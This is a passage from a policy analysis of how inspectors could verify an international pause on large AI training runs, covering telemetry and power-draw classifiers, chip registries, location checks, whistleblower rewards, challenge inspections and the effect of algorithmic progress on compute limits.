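They recorded 1,404 runs on nine models of Nvidia chip, including 421 runs of training disguised as something else. They then fitted a random forest, a program that takes a vote among many decision trees, to 30-second stretches of the readings. It classified 98.2 per cent of stretches correctly. All the stretches from one run stayed on the same side of the split between fitting and testing, but the program could have seen other runs of the same workload. Other tests held out more:

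| What the program had not seen before | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| The particular run | 98.2% |
| The model of chip | at least 99.4% |
| The type of disguise, with several chips training together | at least 99.6% |
| The type of disguise, average | 95.2% |
| The type of disguise, when the evader had studied an earlier version of the program | 43% to 87% |

The lowest figure is for training that changes only a small part of an existing model and is mixed with ordinary inference. This is a serious gap, because MIRI's draft limits post-training to a tenth of the compute it allows for other training. The program detected every disguise after being trained on examples of it, so inspectors would do much better against known disguises than new ones.

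False alarms are a bigger practical problem than one would expect from the headline figure. The program wrongly flagged 3.06 per cent of the 30-second stretches that contained no training. A chip produces 2,880 such stretches a day, so one that did no training would cause about 88 false alarms daily. Inspectors would have to combine many readings before acting, and this would help less if most of the errors came from a few unusual kinds of lawful work.

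The results also depend on honest counters. Rahman and Tajdari list three conditions:

- The owner cannot alter the readings on the chip.
- The chip signs the readings it sends, in a way that prevents the owner from replaying old ones.
- The monitoring program proves that nobody has replaced it.

A cloud company that monitors its customers can come close to this already, because it controls the machines. But a state that owns the machines could invent the readings, and Scher and colleagues expect that developing hardware able to resist a state will take years. The tests also used single machines with at most eight chips, so they give no direct evidence about large clusters.

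### Measuring the current from outside

Inspectors could avoid trusting the chip by measuring the electricity it draws. In *Workload Identification with Physical Side Channels for AI Governance*, Gargiulo and Kulp (2026) clamped a current probe around the power cables of one Nvidia H200 and made 930 five-second recordings of 17 language models and 25 other kinds of work. A classifier separated training, inference and other computing with 97 per cent accuracy on models that were not in its training data.

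The clearest sign of training was the optimizer's update to the weights, when the chip mostly moves numbers to and from memory and its power draw dips briefly. Four methods of disguising the update slowed training by between 28 and 69 per cent. The classifier detected three of them at least 99 per cent of the time, although it had not been trained on them. It detected the fourth, again a form of partial fine-tuning, only 48 to 88 per cent of the time, but adding a rule for detecting the dip raised this to at least 98 per cent.

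A second experiment suggests that such classifiers do not transfer well. Kimpson (2026), in *Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current*, ran Gargiulo and Kulp's two published classifiers on new recordings from an H200. The version hardened against disguises flagged every stretch when the chip was processing users' prompts, a normal part of inference. The other version rarely made that mistake but missed one of three hidden training runs entirely.

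Kimpson proposes recording the current during each kind of work the owner has declared and raising an alarm whenever the current differs from these recordings. This way, inspectors do not need examples of every way of disguising training. The method flagged at least 99.9 per cent of the stretches that contained hidden training. It also caught all 188 episodes of training hidden within inference on the test day, usually within three seconds.

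The detector raised only one false alarm in 8.8 hours, but the chip was idle for all but 28 minutes of that time. With so little inference in the test, the false alarm rate on a working chip could be as high as six an hour. The declared work also came from a single small model. A commercial site runs many models under changing loads, and the detector would need recordings of them all.

The recordings are the weak point, because if the owner includes some training in them, the monitor can miss later training without any sign of failure. Inspectors would have to supervise the recording and regularly test the monitor with known training runs. An alarm means only that the chip did something undeclared, so someone still has to find out what it was.

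### One meter for a whole building

Fitting a probe to every chip would be a huge job. Kimpson, Baker and Graham (2026), in *Detecting AI Training in Datacentre Power*, studied using a single meter on a building's power supply. Unlike in a search of utility records for unknown sites, inspectors would own the meter and read it several times a second.

In ordinary large-scale training, all the chips calculate and then exchange gradients in step, so their power draw rises and falls about once a second. Inference lacks this shared rhythm because requests arrive and finish at different times. But the rhythm of a training run drifts as chips heat up or slow down, so a test for one fixed frequency soon stops detecting it.

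Kimpson and colleagues borrowed a method from sonar that follows a drifting tone. It divides five minutes of readings into 36 overlapping frames and looks for the path through them with the highest score:

score = (L_1 + L_2 + … + L_36 − J) ÷ 36

L is the logarithm of how far the chosen frequency stands out from the others in that frame, and J is the total number of steps by which the path changes frequency. A steady or slowly drifting rhythm scores well, while random noise makes the path jump between frequencies, which lowers the score.

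In tests on simulated power readings, the method detected at least 96 per cent of undisguised training when the threshold was set to give false alarms in 1 per cent of five-minute periods. The meter must take at least two readings a second, each averaged over no more than half a second.

Only one of eight disguises hid training reliably. It made the training steps very irregular, and its strongest form escaped detection in 73 per cent of five-minute periods. But a real run lasts much longer, and after a day of combined readings the method had caught 87 per cent of these runs, with false alarms for about 0.1 per cent of innocent sites. The irregular steps also made training less efficient, requiring 93 per cent more compute to reach the same loss in an experiment with a small model.

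These results are encouraging for detecting a site that secretly devotes itself to training, but they provide little evidence about detecting one that diverts a small share of its chips. In the main simulation, one job accounts for 90 per cent of the peak power available to AI work. The method still worked when that share fell to 20 per cent. However, the simulation includes four small training runs, each using 1.25 per cent of that power, as part of the normal background. At a site with 100,000 H100s, 1.25 per cent is 1,250 chips, enough to perform 10^24 operations in just over three weeks. Inspectors enforcing MIRI's limit would need separate meters for much smaller groups of chips.

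The method also covers only training in which the chips run in lockstep. Nobody has tested it on replicas that synchronize every few minutes and otherwise run at their own pace. Other regular loads can trigger false alarms, and a large battery between the meter and the chips could smooth out the rhythm in power draw. Inspectors could respond by moving the meter between the battery and the chips.

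### How much work a meter could miss

A meter might also show whether a site used more energy than its declared work required, but *Can Power Draw Constrain Covert Compute?* (Kimpson, Baker and Graham, 2026) found that energy totals alone are a weak check.

The difficulty is that the energy used per operation varies with the number format, the numbers being multiplied and the chip's voltage. On an Nvidia A100, declared 16-bit work used between 1.10 and 2.19 picojoules per operation, while the most efficient hidden work used 0.51. An owner can do the declared work efficiently, let inspectors assume that it used more energy, and use the difference for other work.

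Let h be the share of the chip's capacity that the declared work uses. The hidden work, as a share of the same capacity, has to satisfy two limits:

energy: hidden share ≤ h × (2.19 − 1.10) ÷ 0.51 + 0.26

time: hidden share ≤ 2 × (1 − h)

The 0.26 covers uncertainty about how much power the chip uses when it is not calculating. The 2 is there because hidden work in 8-bit arithmetic can run twice as fast as declared work in 16-bit. The two limits are equal, at 1.16, when h is 0.42. In the worst case, inspectors could not rule out that the chip did more hidden operations than it could have done if it had spent the whole period on declared work.

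This worst case may be impossible in practice, because it assumes that everything favours the evader at once. Kimpson and colleagues actually managed to hide a share of 0.41. Inspectors can lower the theoretical limit if they know more:

| What inspectors know or assume, cumulatively | Largest hidden share |
|---|---|
| Total energy and the number format of the declared work | 1.16 |
| The energy the declared work uses when they rerun it | 0.34 |
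| The hidden work costs as much energy as running a real language model | 0.071 |
| The chip was never cold and idle | 0.059 |

The second row requires inspectors to know the chip's clock speed, and no method of checking this independently is ready for use. Without knowing that speed, rerunning the work lowers the limit only to about 1. All the figures come from A100s, and the energy readings come from the chips themselves instead of an outside meter.

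Even the best figure, a hidden share of 5.9 per cent, would be too high for MIRI's draft. If it applied to a site with 100,000 H100s, the hidden share could reach the draft's limit of 10^24 operations in two days. Reaching 10^27 operations would take more than five years, so the check would be useful for a treaty with that limit.

### Rerunning declared work

Inspectors could check the declared work more directly by repeating some of it. For inference, they could log the requests sent to a group of chips and the answers returned, then rerun a sample of the requests on their own machines and compare the answers. This would also support the energy calculation, which assumes that the declared work happened.

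For training, the idea goes back to *What does it take to catch a Chinchilla?* (Shavit, 2023). Each chip would save a copy of the weights in its memory at random moments, along with a short digital fingerprint that inspectors could collect later. The owner would keep a record of every training run, including its data, settings and intermediate weights. Inspectors would then check that the recorded training would produce the saved weights. Repeating the whole run would take as much compute as the original, and small hardware differences would prevent an exact match, so inspectors would test the record in other ways, such as rerunning parts of the training. A chip that only serves an existing model is easier to check, because its weights should match that model's and never change.

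Inspectors would not have to visit every chip. Suppose a site has 100,000 H100s and a forbidden run of 10^24 FLOP occupies a few of them for a year. At full rated speed, the run needs 32 chips. Shavit assumes that a chip saves its weights about once every ten days, which gives a 95 per cent chance of at least one copy in a month. The chance that a randomly chosen chip holds evidence is then

q = (32 ÷ 100,000) × 0.95 = 0.0003

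and for a 90 per cent chance of finding at least one such chip, the number of inspections needed in a year is

n = ln(0.1) ÷ ln(1 − q) = about 7,600

For a run of 1.3 × 10^26 FLOP, 60 inspections would be enough. With 10 million chips in the world, detecting the smaller run would require about 760,000 inspections a year. Shavit expects one inspector to manage at least 1,000 a year, so this would take up to 760 inspectors, a large but not unreasonable number given that the International Atomic Energy Agency had 280 in 2021. The guarantee applies only to runs at least twice the legal limit, since weights saved before a run reaches the limit are not evidence of a violation.

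The scheme needs chips that reliably save model weights. Shavit doubts that any chip can resist an owner with unlimited physical access, but expects most tampering to leave damage an inspector could see. Many older chips lack the necessary security features.

### Limiting the links between groups of chips

Inspectors could also try to make large-scale training impractical by limiting interconnect. Chips within a small group would keep their fast connections, but connections between groups would be very slow, making it hard to exchange gradients between replicas in different groups. Inference would be affected much less, because a group that holds a complete model can answer requests without communicating with other groups.

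In a July 2026 analysis, MIRI estimated the data rates for training and serving DeepSeek-R1, which has 671 billion parameters. A full set of gradients is 1.34 TB, so a training step every ten seconds requires more than 100 GB per second. A group of 72 chips serving the model produces perhaps 720,000 tokens per second, which is only 1.4 MB per second at two bytes per token.

The researchers then measured traffic between two machines with two A100s each:

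| Work | Traffic between machines |
|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 2 to 3 GB per second |
| DiLoCo, synchronizing every 500 steps | bursts of 150 to 200 MB per second |
| Generating images | peaks of about 700 KB per second |
| Generating text | about 10 KB per second |

One proposal would limit traffic to 1 MB per second. The training method DiLoCo cut total traffic about a hundredfold, but its bursts of traffic still set off the proposal's alarm, and MIRI concluded that the limit works against DiLoCo.

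That conclusion is too optimistic because the test did not compress the updates. In the earlier example of two rooms training a model of 90 billion parameters, a compressed update is 2.5 GB. Sending it at 1 MB per second would take 42 minutes, or about 150 training steps, well within the 500-step interval tested with DiLoCo. If the rooms synchronize every 30 steps, they exchange an average of 5 MB per second, while MIRI estimates that 16 chips serving a model would need about 0.3 MB per second. Compression and less frequent exchanges thus reduce the ratio of training traffic to serving traffic from about 100,000 to about 15, and longer intervals could eliminate the difference. Researchers have not tested such long intervals with heavy compression on a model this large, but a treaty should not depend on the combination failing.

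A stricter version could still work. Groups that serve complete models have little need to communicate with each other, so inspectors could block those links and let each group communicate only with its users. They could also install network taps, which record the data passing through a cable rather than just its volume. These taps would provide the log of requests and answers needed for reruns.

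An interconnect limit cannot stop training inside one group of chips. A single rack of 72 GB200s is at least as fast as about 160 H100s, and could reach 10^24 FLOP in about half a year without exchanging data with other racks. MIRI also points out that reinforcement learning consists largely of inference and may need little network traffic. MIRI's prototype monitoring software runs on the owner's machines and is easy to fool, so it would not constrain a dishonest owner.

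### Jobs split among cloud providers

A developer who rents chips could instead split a training run among several cloud companies. Seferis and Fist, whose scheme for detecting this appeared earlier, call it "compute structuring", after the practice of splitting up bank deposits to avoid reporting rules.

Under their scheme, the companies would report large jobs to a regulator without seeing a customer's code or data. They already keep records of chip use and traffic and measure energy use, and some record how busy each chip is. They could report all of this under a customer number instead of a name.

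A job counts as training if the customer says so, or if it exceeds all three of the scheme's thresholds, for operations, speed and internal bandwidth. If it exceeds only one or two, it counts as potential training. When the program adds up a customer's related jobs, it also checks their combined speed. Seferis and Fist would set the speed threshold so that a developer who stayed below it would need at least three or four years to train a frontier model, by which time the model would be out of date.

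For a limit of 10^26 FLOP, that speed is roughly equal to 1,000 H100s, and few customers rent so many. For MIRI's limit of 10^24, it is about 11 H100s. Nearly everyone who rented two ordinary servers would then need a closer look, but Seferis and Fist accept needless inspections on the assumption that only a few companies can afford frontier training.

The search also starts from a single customer, so it would miss a run divided among firms that appear unrelated, unless identity checks revealed a common owner. Someone also has to decide whether a flagged job is really training. Rahman and Tajdari argue that the whole scheme fails if customers can disguise training from the company that hosts it, and they offer their classifier as a way to detect it. Seferis and Fist answer that a disguise cannot reduce the number of operations training needs. That holds for a large job, but it leaves the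 regulator with a list of large jobs, most of them lawful.

The scheme is still an untested design. The telemetry and power studies have tested methods for detecting disguised training, but mostly on one machine or in simulation.

### If governments do not trust the monitoring

Rival states may decide that none of these checks is reliable enough. *The Closing Window* suggests two cruder options. Each state could let the other see everything its chips run, or it could switch the chips off and let foreign inspectors confirm that they have no power. Inspectors can check a disconnected chip without knowing machine learning. But switching the chips off would end their owners' income from inference and make a pause much harder for governments to accept.

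## Tracing chips, money and people, and proving a violation

Checks on registered chips work only after somebody has found the chips. A hidden room of 16 H100s may look ordinary from the street, but investigators can start from the factory that made the chips, the people who paid for them or the people who installed them.

### Following chips from the factory

Under a chip registry, owners must report every AI chip they acquire, sell or scrap, so that each serial number has a known holder. Researchers proposed one in 2023 to stop smugglers from taking American chips to China. Rahman expects a registry to work especially well against distributed training, because scattered chips waste some of their work, so the evader must buy more. This is true of large runs, but the smallest simulated run keeps 80 per cent of its compute, so its operator needs 32 chips instead of the roughly 26 needed at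 a single site.

Newly made chips are the easiest to follow. *How to Catch a GPU* points out that only three firms make high-bandwidth memory, ASML alone makes the lithography machines for the most advanced chips, and TSMC makes almost all advanced processors. Article VI of MIRI's draft relies on this concentration. Inspectors would follow each new chip from fabrication through packaging and sale to installation in a declared cluster, and any factory they could not monitor would have to stop production.

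*How to Catch a GPU* considers this enough to keep new chips under control, but concedes that chips become easier to divert in transit as the number needed for a violation falls. The two-room run needs only four standard eight-chip servers.

Tracking also fails if a manufacturer is wrong about who its customer is. The chairman of a US House committee wrote that Huawei had obtained millions of processor dies from TSMC through a front company, according to Tom's Hardware's *US lawmaker wants gov't to enforce regulation*. By comparison, the largest run in Rahman's simulator uses about 75,000 chips.

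### The chips already sold

Even perfect tracking of new chips would not cover the chips people already own. Using Epoch AI's data, *How to Catch a GPU* reports that 15.7 million of the world's 20.2 million leading AI chips can be traced to the company that owns them. Of the other 4.5 million, 1.12 million are attributed to China as a whole, and 3.36 million belong to small known companies and unknown owners. Investigators could probably trace many of these, which would leave roughly a million chips with no known owner. The figures date from July 2026 at the latest, and manufacturers have sold more chips since.

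A covert run would need very few of that million. The last column of the table shows how complete a registry of all 20.2 million chips would have to be to leave too few unregistered for the run.

| Simulated run | Chips needed | Share of one million untraced chips | Completeness required |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10^24 FLOP | 32 | 0.003% | 99.9998% |
| 10^25 FLOP | 544 | 0.05% | 99.997% |
| 10^26 FLOP | 75,296 | 7.5% | 99.6% |

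A registry of goods sold through resellers is unlikely to be 99.997 per cent complete. But it could plausibly constrain the largest run, because that run would require gathering a noticeable share of the world's untraced chips.

Ownership records also don't show where a chip is. A company with 100,000 registered H100s could move 544 of them to rented rooms and still appear in the records as their lawful owner. Inspectors would have to check serial numbers at the declared site to notice that half a per cent were missing.

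### Checking location by signal delay

A chip could report its own location, but its owner might falsify the report. Signal delay gives a check that is harder to fake. A server at a known place sends the chip a random number, the chip signs it with a secret key stored in its hardware, and the server times the reply. No signal travels faster than light, so

distance ≤ speed of light × round-trip time ÷ 2

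A reply after 10 milliseconds means the chip is within 1,500 km of the server, or about 1,000 km if the signal went through optical fibre, where light travels a third more slowly. The owner can delay a reply to make the chip seem further away, but cannot make it seem nearer without extracting the key.

This is precise enough for export controls, which need to check whether a chip sold to Malaysia is now in China. It is much less useful against someone who keeps the chips in the same region. Even a one-millisecond reply only places a chip within a circle with a radius of 100 to 150 km, which could contain both a declared data centre and a rented room where its owner has moved some chips. Rahman writes that the authorities could use reported locations to track down nodes, but signal delay alone would rarely lead them to a building.

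Rahman also suggests that the authorities would notice if many chips stopped reporting, but this too depends on how many. At the rate Meta recorded when it trained Llama 3.1-405B, 20.2 million chips would have about 400 hardware failures an hour. If one failure in a hundred permanently disabled a chip, about 100 chips would stop reporting every day for innocent reasons, and another 32 over several months would not stand out. Inspectors would have to see each dead chip, as MIRI's draft requires for registered clusters.

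### Licences that expire

Under offline licensing, a chip works only while it holds a valid licence, which its owner must renew with the authority from time to time. If the authority renewed licences only for chips that inspectors had recently seen, hidden chips would stop working without anyone having to find them, which in principle makes this approach stronger than any search.

Rahman also describes a fixed set, which lets a chip communicate at high bandwidth only with a group of chips approved in advance. Rahman writes that this would directly block the communication DiLoCo depends on, but that seems doubtful because the nodes in Rahman's own model exchange less than 40 Mbit/s over ordinary connections. To block DiLoCo, a fixed set would have to restrict slow links too, which also carry users' requests and answers.

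Location checks and licences miss most chips already sold. Rahman explains that current chips lack these mechanisms and that manufacturers can add them later only if the chip already has suitable firmware, so the gap will last as long as today's chips remain useful. Scher and colleagues are more hopeful and think refitting could take one to two years if the authorities are already tracking the chips, which they would not be for an evader's chips.

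Some tracking of chips in use has begun. On 30 November 2026, Nvidia announced that it would require foreign "neoclouds", companies that rent out AI chips, to run software that can report the location of their processors for US government audits. *US Congress moves closer to tougher curbs on Nvidia, chip sales* (Eastland) covers both this announcement and the Chip Security Act, a bill that would make the US Commerce Department require location tracking or inventory monitoring for advanced chips sent abroad. By 4 December, congressional leaders had agreed to attach the bill to the annual defence package, which Congress had not yet passed.

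The version that a House committee passed in March gives the department a year to issue the requirement and lets periodic audits replace tracking. Rehman (2026) objects in *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act* that owners could move chips before an expected audit. The Act's scope is a bigger limitation for a training pause. It covers only chips that leave the United States, so American evaders and anyone using chips made in China could ignore it.

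### Money

Rahman argues that investigators could watch for split purchases of AI hardware, just as banks watch for split deposits, and audit organisations they suspect. Rahman thinks spending on this scale is easy to detect when private firms do it in a market economy.

The argument is convincing for the amounts given as examples, $441 million and several billion dollars, but weaker for the cheaper runs. Each room costs about $800,000 in the two-room run and about $900,000 in the run of 10^25 FLOP. Thousands of ordinary businesses spend that much on computers, so no single purchase would look odd. Investigators would have to connect the buyers, for instance through a shared director, bank account or delivery address.

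Sellers could report everyone who buys more than one H100-equivalent, which would give investigators a list to compare with leases and electricity contracts. MIRI's draft does not require this. *How to Catch a GPU* compares eight proposals, of which seven include a registry of chip locations but only two include financial intelligence. That seems like an oversight, since payment records already exist and cover chips of every age.

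Export-control cases suggest investigators would work slowly. US officials have been investigating since 2024 whether Megaspeed, a Singapore company, diverted Nvidia chips to China, according to Hindustan Times' *Jensen Huang Affair Revives Push for Chip Restrictions on Capitol Hill*. The Justice Department now leads the inquiry, which has already lasted about as long as the longest run in Rahman's model. Megaspeed says it complies with the law. The official in charge of US export controls told Congress in July that investigators had more cases and leads than they could handle, according to Mondaq's *Export Controls Are Entering A New Era*.

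A government that breaks the treaty needs to buy very little, because it can take chips from a state laboratory. It can also order its own banks and sellers not to disclose its purchases.

### People who might report

Installing and repairing chips at many sites takes more people than running one data centre, and any of them might report it. Rahman therefore thinks whistleblowing suits this threat particularly well. Unlike location checks, it also works regardless of the chips' age.

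The number of people who would know about a run depends on its size. The run of 10^25 FLOP needs only 34 nodes without the memory rule and perhaps 57 to 170 with it, rather than the tens of thousands in MIRI's April summary. At Meta's failure rate, the 544 chips in those 34 nodes would have one hardware failure about every four days. Two or three technicians could handle that without knowing what the chips were computing. An electrician who wired a server cabinet would have nothing to report unless someone had explained what a forbidden run might look like.

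A simple calculation shows why numbers matter. Suppose each insider who understands the project has a 1 per cent chance per year of reporting it, and that each decides independently. With n insiders over T years, the chance that at least one reports is

1 − 0.99^(n × T)

| Insiders | Six months | Two years |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 5% | 18% |
| 50 | 22% | 63% |
| 250 | 72% | 99% |

The 1 per cent figure is invented, but any small figure gives the same pattern. A project with 250 insiders is very likely to leak within two years even if almost all of them are loyal, while one with ten would probably stay secret. *How to Catch a GPU* makes the same point about small facilities, which employ fewer people and leave fewer traces.

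In a state project, insiders' decisions about whether to report are correlated, because the same security service chooses and watches them all, can threaten their families, and may convince them all that the work is lawful and patriotic. Suppose there is an even chance that the state has made reporting impossible for everyone, and that otherwise each insider has a 2 per cent yearly chance of reporting. The average is still 1 per cent, but the chance of exposure with 250 insiders over two years falls from 99 per cent, if their decisions were independent, to 50 per cent. Adding more insiders cannot raise it above 50 per cent.

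Article X of MIRI's draft is meant to weaken the state's hold over potential whistleblowers. It covers employees, contractors, suppliers and officials, along with their families, and cancels any confidentiality agreement that would stop them from reporting. Governments would have to offer them asylum and safe travel, and mistreating a whistleblower would itself violate the international agreement. Scher and colleagues point to Cold War precedents, including a 1949 US law that admitted up to 100 defectors a year with their immediate families. They note that nuclear safeguards have no comparable protection for informants. But asylum helps only people who can leave the country, and a careful state would not let its key staff travel.

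Under Article IX, American and Chinese officials would interview former AI researchers and track where they work, which could help detect violations even if nobody comes forward. Scher and colleagues estimate that the leading companies have about 5,000 research staff, of whom perhaps a few hundred are essential to the most advanced work. If twenty of those people left their jobs without clearly explaining what they were doing, that could justify a closer look. An evader who relied on published methods and less well-known engineers would avoid this check.

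### Paying for information

The United States already pays people who report securities fraud 10 to 30 per cent of the resulting penalties. The *Stop Stealing our Chips Act*, a US Senate bill, would pay informants the same share of fines collected for export control violations, including smuggling AI chips. Informants would not have to be US citizens, and they could report anonymously, though officials might ask for a name before paying. The Commerce Department would have 60 days to decide whether a report was credible. An employee sacked for reporting could sue for reinstatement and double back pay.

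The bill does not appear to be law yet. The Senate passed it by unanimous consent on 20 May 2026, and the latest action recorded in wtfvote.us' *Stop Stealing our Chips Act* is "held at the desk". A House committee approved a separate version 43 to 1 in April, according to wtfvote.us. Kean, that version's sponsor, then proposed in *Amendment to Rules Comm. Print 119–33* to add it to a larger bill, apparently the defence package. Eastland names three chip measures that congressional leaders have since agreed to include in that package, and this bill is not one of them.

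Rahman proposes a parallel programme for unauthorised training runs. Rewards could be large in cases against companies. US officials recently fined one software firm $95 million over exports, and an informant's share of a fine that size would be between $9.5 million and $28.5 million. But a reward tied to a fine is worth nothing if nobody can collect the fine, as with a foreign government. To attract informants from state projects, a treaty would have to offer them a fixed sum from a common fund.

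### How Rahman rates each measure

Rahman rates six countermeasures by how well they would work against private evaders and against states, and by the burden on everyone else.

| Measure | Against private evaders | Against states | Burden on others | Recommended? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chip registry with location checks | High | Medium | Low | Yes |
| Whistleblower programmes | High | Low | Very low | Yes |
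| Memory threshold of 1,280 GB | Medium | Medium | Low | Yes |
| Challenge inspections | Medium | Medium | Low | Yes |
| Bandwidth caps | High | Low | Extreme | No |
| Monitoring by internet providers | Very low | Very low | Medium | No |

These ratings are one researcher's judgements, not based on estimated probabilities, and they assume that governments have put each measure in place. The top row combines a registry, which governments could start now, with location checks that most existing chips cannot perform. The whistleblower rating assumes a fairly large workforce, which the cheapest runs don't need.

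No measure gets a high rating against a state. Rahman writes that none would individually defeat a determined state, but concludes that a combination would let governance continue "without loopholes". The ratings do not support that conclusion, because measures reinforce each other only if they fail for different reasons. A state that controls its own registry, banks, police and staff can make most of them fail together.

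### Why most alarms would be false

Any of these sources might point to a particular room, and the room might well be innocent. Suppose the world has 100,000 lawful clusters too small to register, along with 170 illicit rooms that belong to one hidden run. Investigators have a test that flags 95 per cent of the illicit rooms and wrongly flags 1 per cent of the lawful ones. All these numbers are invented, and the test is probably better than any that exists for rooms of this size. It would produce

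170 × 0.95 = 162 true alarms

100,000 × 0.01 = 1,000 false alarms

Only 162 of the 1,162 alarms, or about one in seven, would be genuine. That share would be lower for smaller runs. The last column of the table assumes that all the flagged rooms are in one country and that inspectors visit 20 of them at random, the most that MIRI's draft would allow in a year.

| Illicit rooms | True alarms | False alarms | Share of alarms that are true | Chance that 20 visits reach an illicit room |
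|---|---|---|---|---|
| 170 | 162 | 1,000 | 14% | 95% |
| 34 | 32 | 1,000 | 3% | 47% |
| 10 | 9.5 | 1,000 | 0.9% | 17% |
| 2 | 1.9 | 1,000 | 0.2% | 4% |

So a test that is wrong six times out of seven could still be very useful against a run with 170 rooms, but it would be close to useless against the two-room run that breaks MIRI's limit.

A second source of evidence helps a great deal. If the flagged rooms went through another test with the same error rates but independent errors, about 153 illicit rooms and only 10 lawful ones would fail both. In practice the errors would overlap. A small AI company that buys chips through a reseller and runs them day and night might look suspicious in its payments, power use and internet traffic, all for the same innocent reason. An insider's tip is worth more than another such measurement because the insider can know what the chips are for.

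### What inspectors could prove in one room

If inspectors reach a node of a hidden training run and the node does not exceed a registration threshold, counting its chips will not prove a violation. The inspectors must show what the chips were doing.

Under MIRI's draft, inspectors need only show that two full rooms share a workload, not that the run passed 10^24 FLOP. The weights could supply the evidence. Replicas start each round of training from the same values, and two separate training runs would never arrive at matching values by chance. If two rooms hold nearly identical weights that do not come from any published model, they have almost certainly been training together. Messages, invoices and the addresses of other machines could also lead inspectors from one room to the rest. Rahman's main argument for inspections is that a single node may expose the whole operation.

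Speed matters because chips lose the contents of their memory when they lose power. In a country that complies with the agreement, police with a search warrant could enter a private evader's room unannounced. Rahman adds that they should visit all the suspected rooms at the same time, because newer training methods continue when some nodes drop out.

Attributing the run to a government is harder. A state can say that a private company acted without its knowledge, and inspectors may find nothing in the room that contradicts this. They would need orders, payments or a witness linking the state to the run.

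### Challenge inspections under Article X

A challenge inspection is a short-notice visit to a site that one party suspects. Under Article X of MIRI's draft, a government may ask for one if it has credible information. The Executive Council must approve the request by consensus, and the inspected country must give access within 24 hours. Until the inspectors enter, officials may watch the site and search people and vehicles that leave. Both the requesting and the inspected government must have approved the team members. No country has to accept more than 20 such inspections a year unless the council changes the limit.

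The approval rule is a serious weakness, because the United States and China, the council's first members, could each veto any inspection on their own territory. Scher and colleagues say they modelled the procedure on the Chemical Weapons Convention, but under that treaty a challenge inspection goes ahead unless three-quarters of its council's members vote within 12 hours to stop it. MIRI's draft would be stronger if it copied this rule, although with only two members the council would also need a different voting system. Even as written, the draft discourages vetoes, because a government that blocks a visit to a suspected room gives its rival a reason to believe the accusation.

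The notice period works better for large sites than for small ones. Nobody can remove 10,000 chips from a building in a day while foreign officials search the lorries. Inspectors who arrive at a small room a day later may find 16 H100s switched off. Those chips are lawful, and the inspectors would have no evidence of training.

The yearly limit also conflicts with Rahman's advice to inspect the whole network together. The 10^25 FLOP run has 34 rooms, so if they were all in one country, inspecting them together would exceed the limit by 14. The draft could avoid this by counting all sites suspected of sharing one workload as a single inspection.

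### Two precedents from nuclear arms control

New START, the 2010 treaty that limited American and Russian nuclear weapons, shows that rivals will let each other count weapons at known sites for years. It is much weaker evidence that they would admit inspectors to a building that they say contains nothing relevant, because its inspectors went to bases that the other side had declared, to check that the weapons there matched the declaration. Rahman nevertheless cites the treaty as a clear precedent for challenge inspections, and writes that the two countries conducted 18 inspections a year from 2011 to 2022. Eighteen was the maximum each country could conduct in a year, and inspections stopped in March 2020 because of the pandemic and never resumed.

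The test-ban negotiations of the early 1960s are a closer parallel to the problem of hidden rooms. The United States and the Soviet Union were discussing a ban on all nuclear tests, including those underground. Seismographs could detect an underground explosion but could not always distinguish it from an earthquake, so the Americans wanted to visit the sites of some suspicious tremors. By early 1963 they had reduced their demand to seven visits a year. The Soviet Union, which regarded the visits as a cover for spying, offered three. Neither side gave way, and the treaty they signed that summer left underground tests legal.

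Neither three nor seven visits could have covered every doubtful tremor. Inspections were meant to deter cheating by making discovery possible, and the two governments disagreed about how much intrusion to accept for that. A limit of 20 visits with more than 1,000 flagged rooms would raise the same dispute. The dispute might be worse, because both sides can measure an earthquake's location, while the evidence for a hidden room may be a secret tip that the accuser does not want to reveal.

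### Whether verification exposes too many secrets

The Soviet objection applies to verification in general. More intrusive inspections give the inspecting country more confidence, but they also reveal more about military bases, commercial methods and weak points it could attack in a war. A government may therefore reject the checks that are thorough enough to reassure its rival. Scher and colleagues list leaks of sensitive information among the drawbacks of their proposal.

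Their safeguards are only partly reassuring. Inspectors could pass on only what is relevant to the agreement. But Article X requires the agency to give the United States and China everything it receives or generates, including inspection results, without filtering. Any secret that an inspector wrote down would therefore reach the inspected country's main rival.

*Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker et al., 2025) divides verification among six largely independent layers. One uses security features built into chips, two use monitoring devices attached to chips, and three rely on people, including whistleblowers and intelligence agencies. No layer has to be conclusive, so a government can refuse the most intrusive version of each and still give its rival reasonable confidence that it is complying.

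Ben Harack and colleagues also combine many checks in *Verification for International AI Governance* (2025). *How to Catch a GPU* reports that their design includes cameras, devices on and off the chip, factory inspections, whistleblower protection and challenge inspections. Both designs include cryptographic proofs of training, which are meant to let an owner show what a chip computed without handing over the model or its data. If these proofs work, a machine checks them and the inspector receives little more than a yes or no.

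This works well for declared data centres, where the secrets are mostly in the software and data. It helps less in the search for hidden rooms, because a cryptographic proof can cover only declared chips. An inspector has to go inside an undeclared building to check it. Visiting a rented room behind a shop exposes almost nothing of military value, but there are so many such rooms that checking them is difficult. A single visit to a building on an air base could expose many military secrets. A state that wanted to hide 32 chips would have good reason to choose the air base, where refusing inspectors would look most reasonable.

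## How better methods and existing models lower the scale to be detected

Every estimate so far of how many chips inspectors must find depends on how much compute it takes to train a dangerous model. That amount falls as researchers improve their methods. An evader can also avoid most of the training by starting from a model that someone else has already trained.

### How a fixed limit weakens

Researchers measure algorithmic progress by how much less compute it takes each year to reach a given level of ability. If the requirement falls by a factor g each year, then after t years a run of C FLOP is as good as a run of

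C × g^t

with the methods available when the treaty began. To keep the permitted models as weak as they were at the start, the parties would have to divide the limit by g^t.

Estimates of g differ a lot. Rahman uses 3 for today's unregulated industry, as do Scher and colleagues. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (Ho and others, 2025) estimates about 6. For a world under the treaty, Rahman assumes 1.5, a gain of 50 per cent a year. MIRI wants its agreement to stop progress in algorithms completely, but Rahman thinks a partial slowdown is more realistic. The 50 per cent comes from correspondence with Scher and colleagues. Nobody can check it against experience, because no government has tried such restrictions.

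| Yearly gain | Worth of a 10^24 run after 2 years | After 5 years | Equally strict limit after 2 years | After 5 years |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5-fold | 2.3 × 10^24 | 7.6 × 10^24 | 4.4 × 10^23 | 1.3 × 10^23 |
| 3-fold | 9.0 × 10^24 | 2.4 × 10^26 | 1.1 × 10^23 | 4.1 × 10^21 |
| 6-fold | 3.6 × 10^25 | 7.8 × 10^27 | 2.8 × 10^22 | 1.3 × 10^20 |

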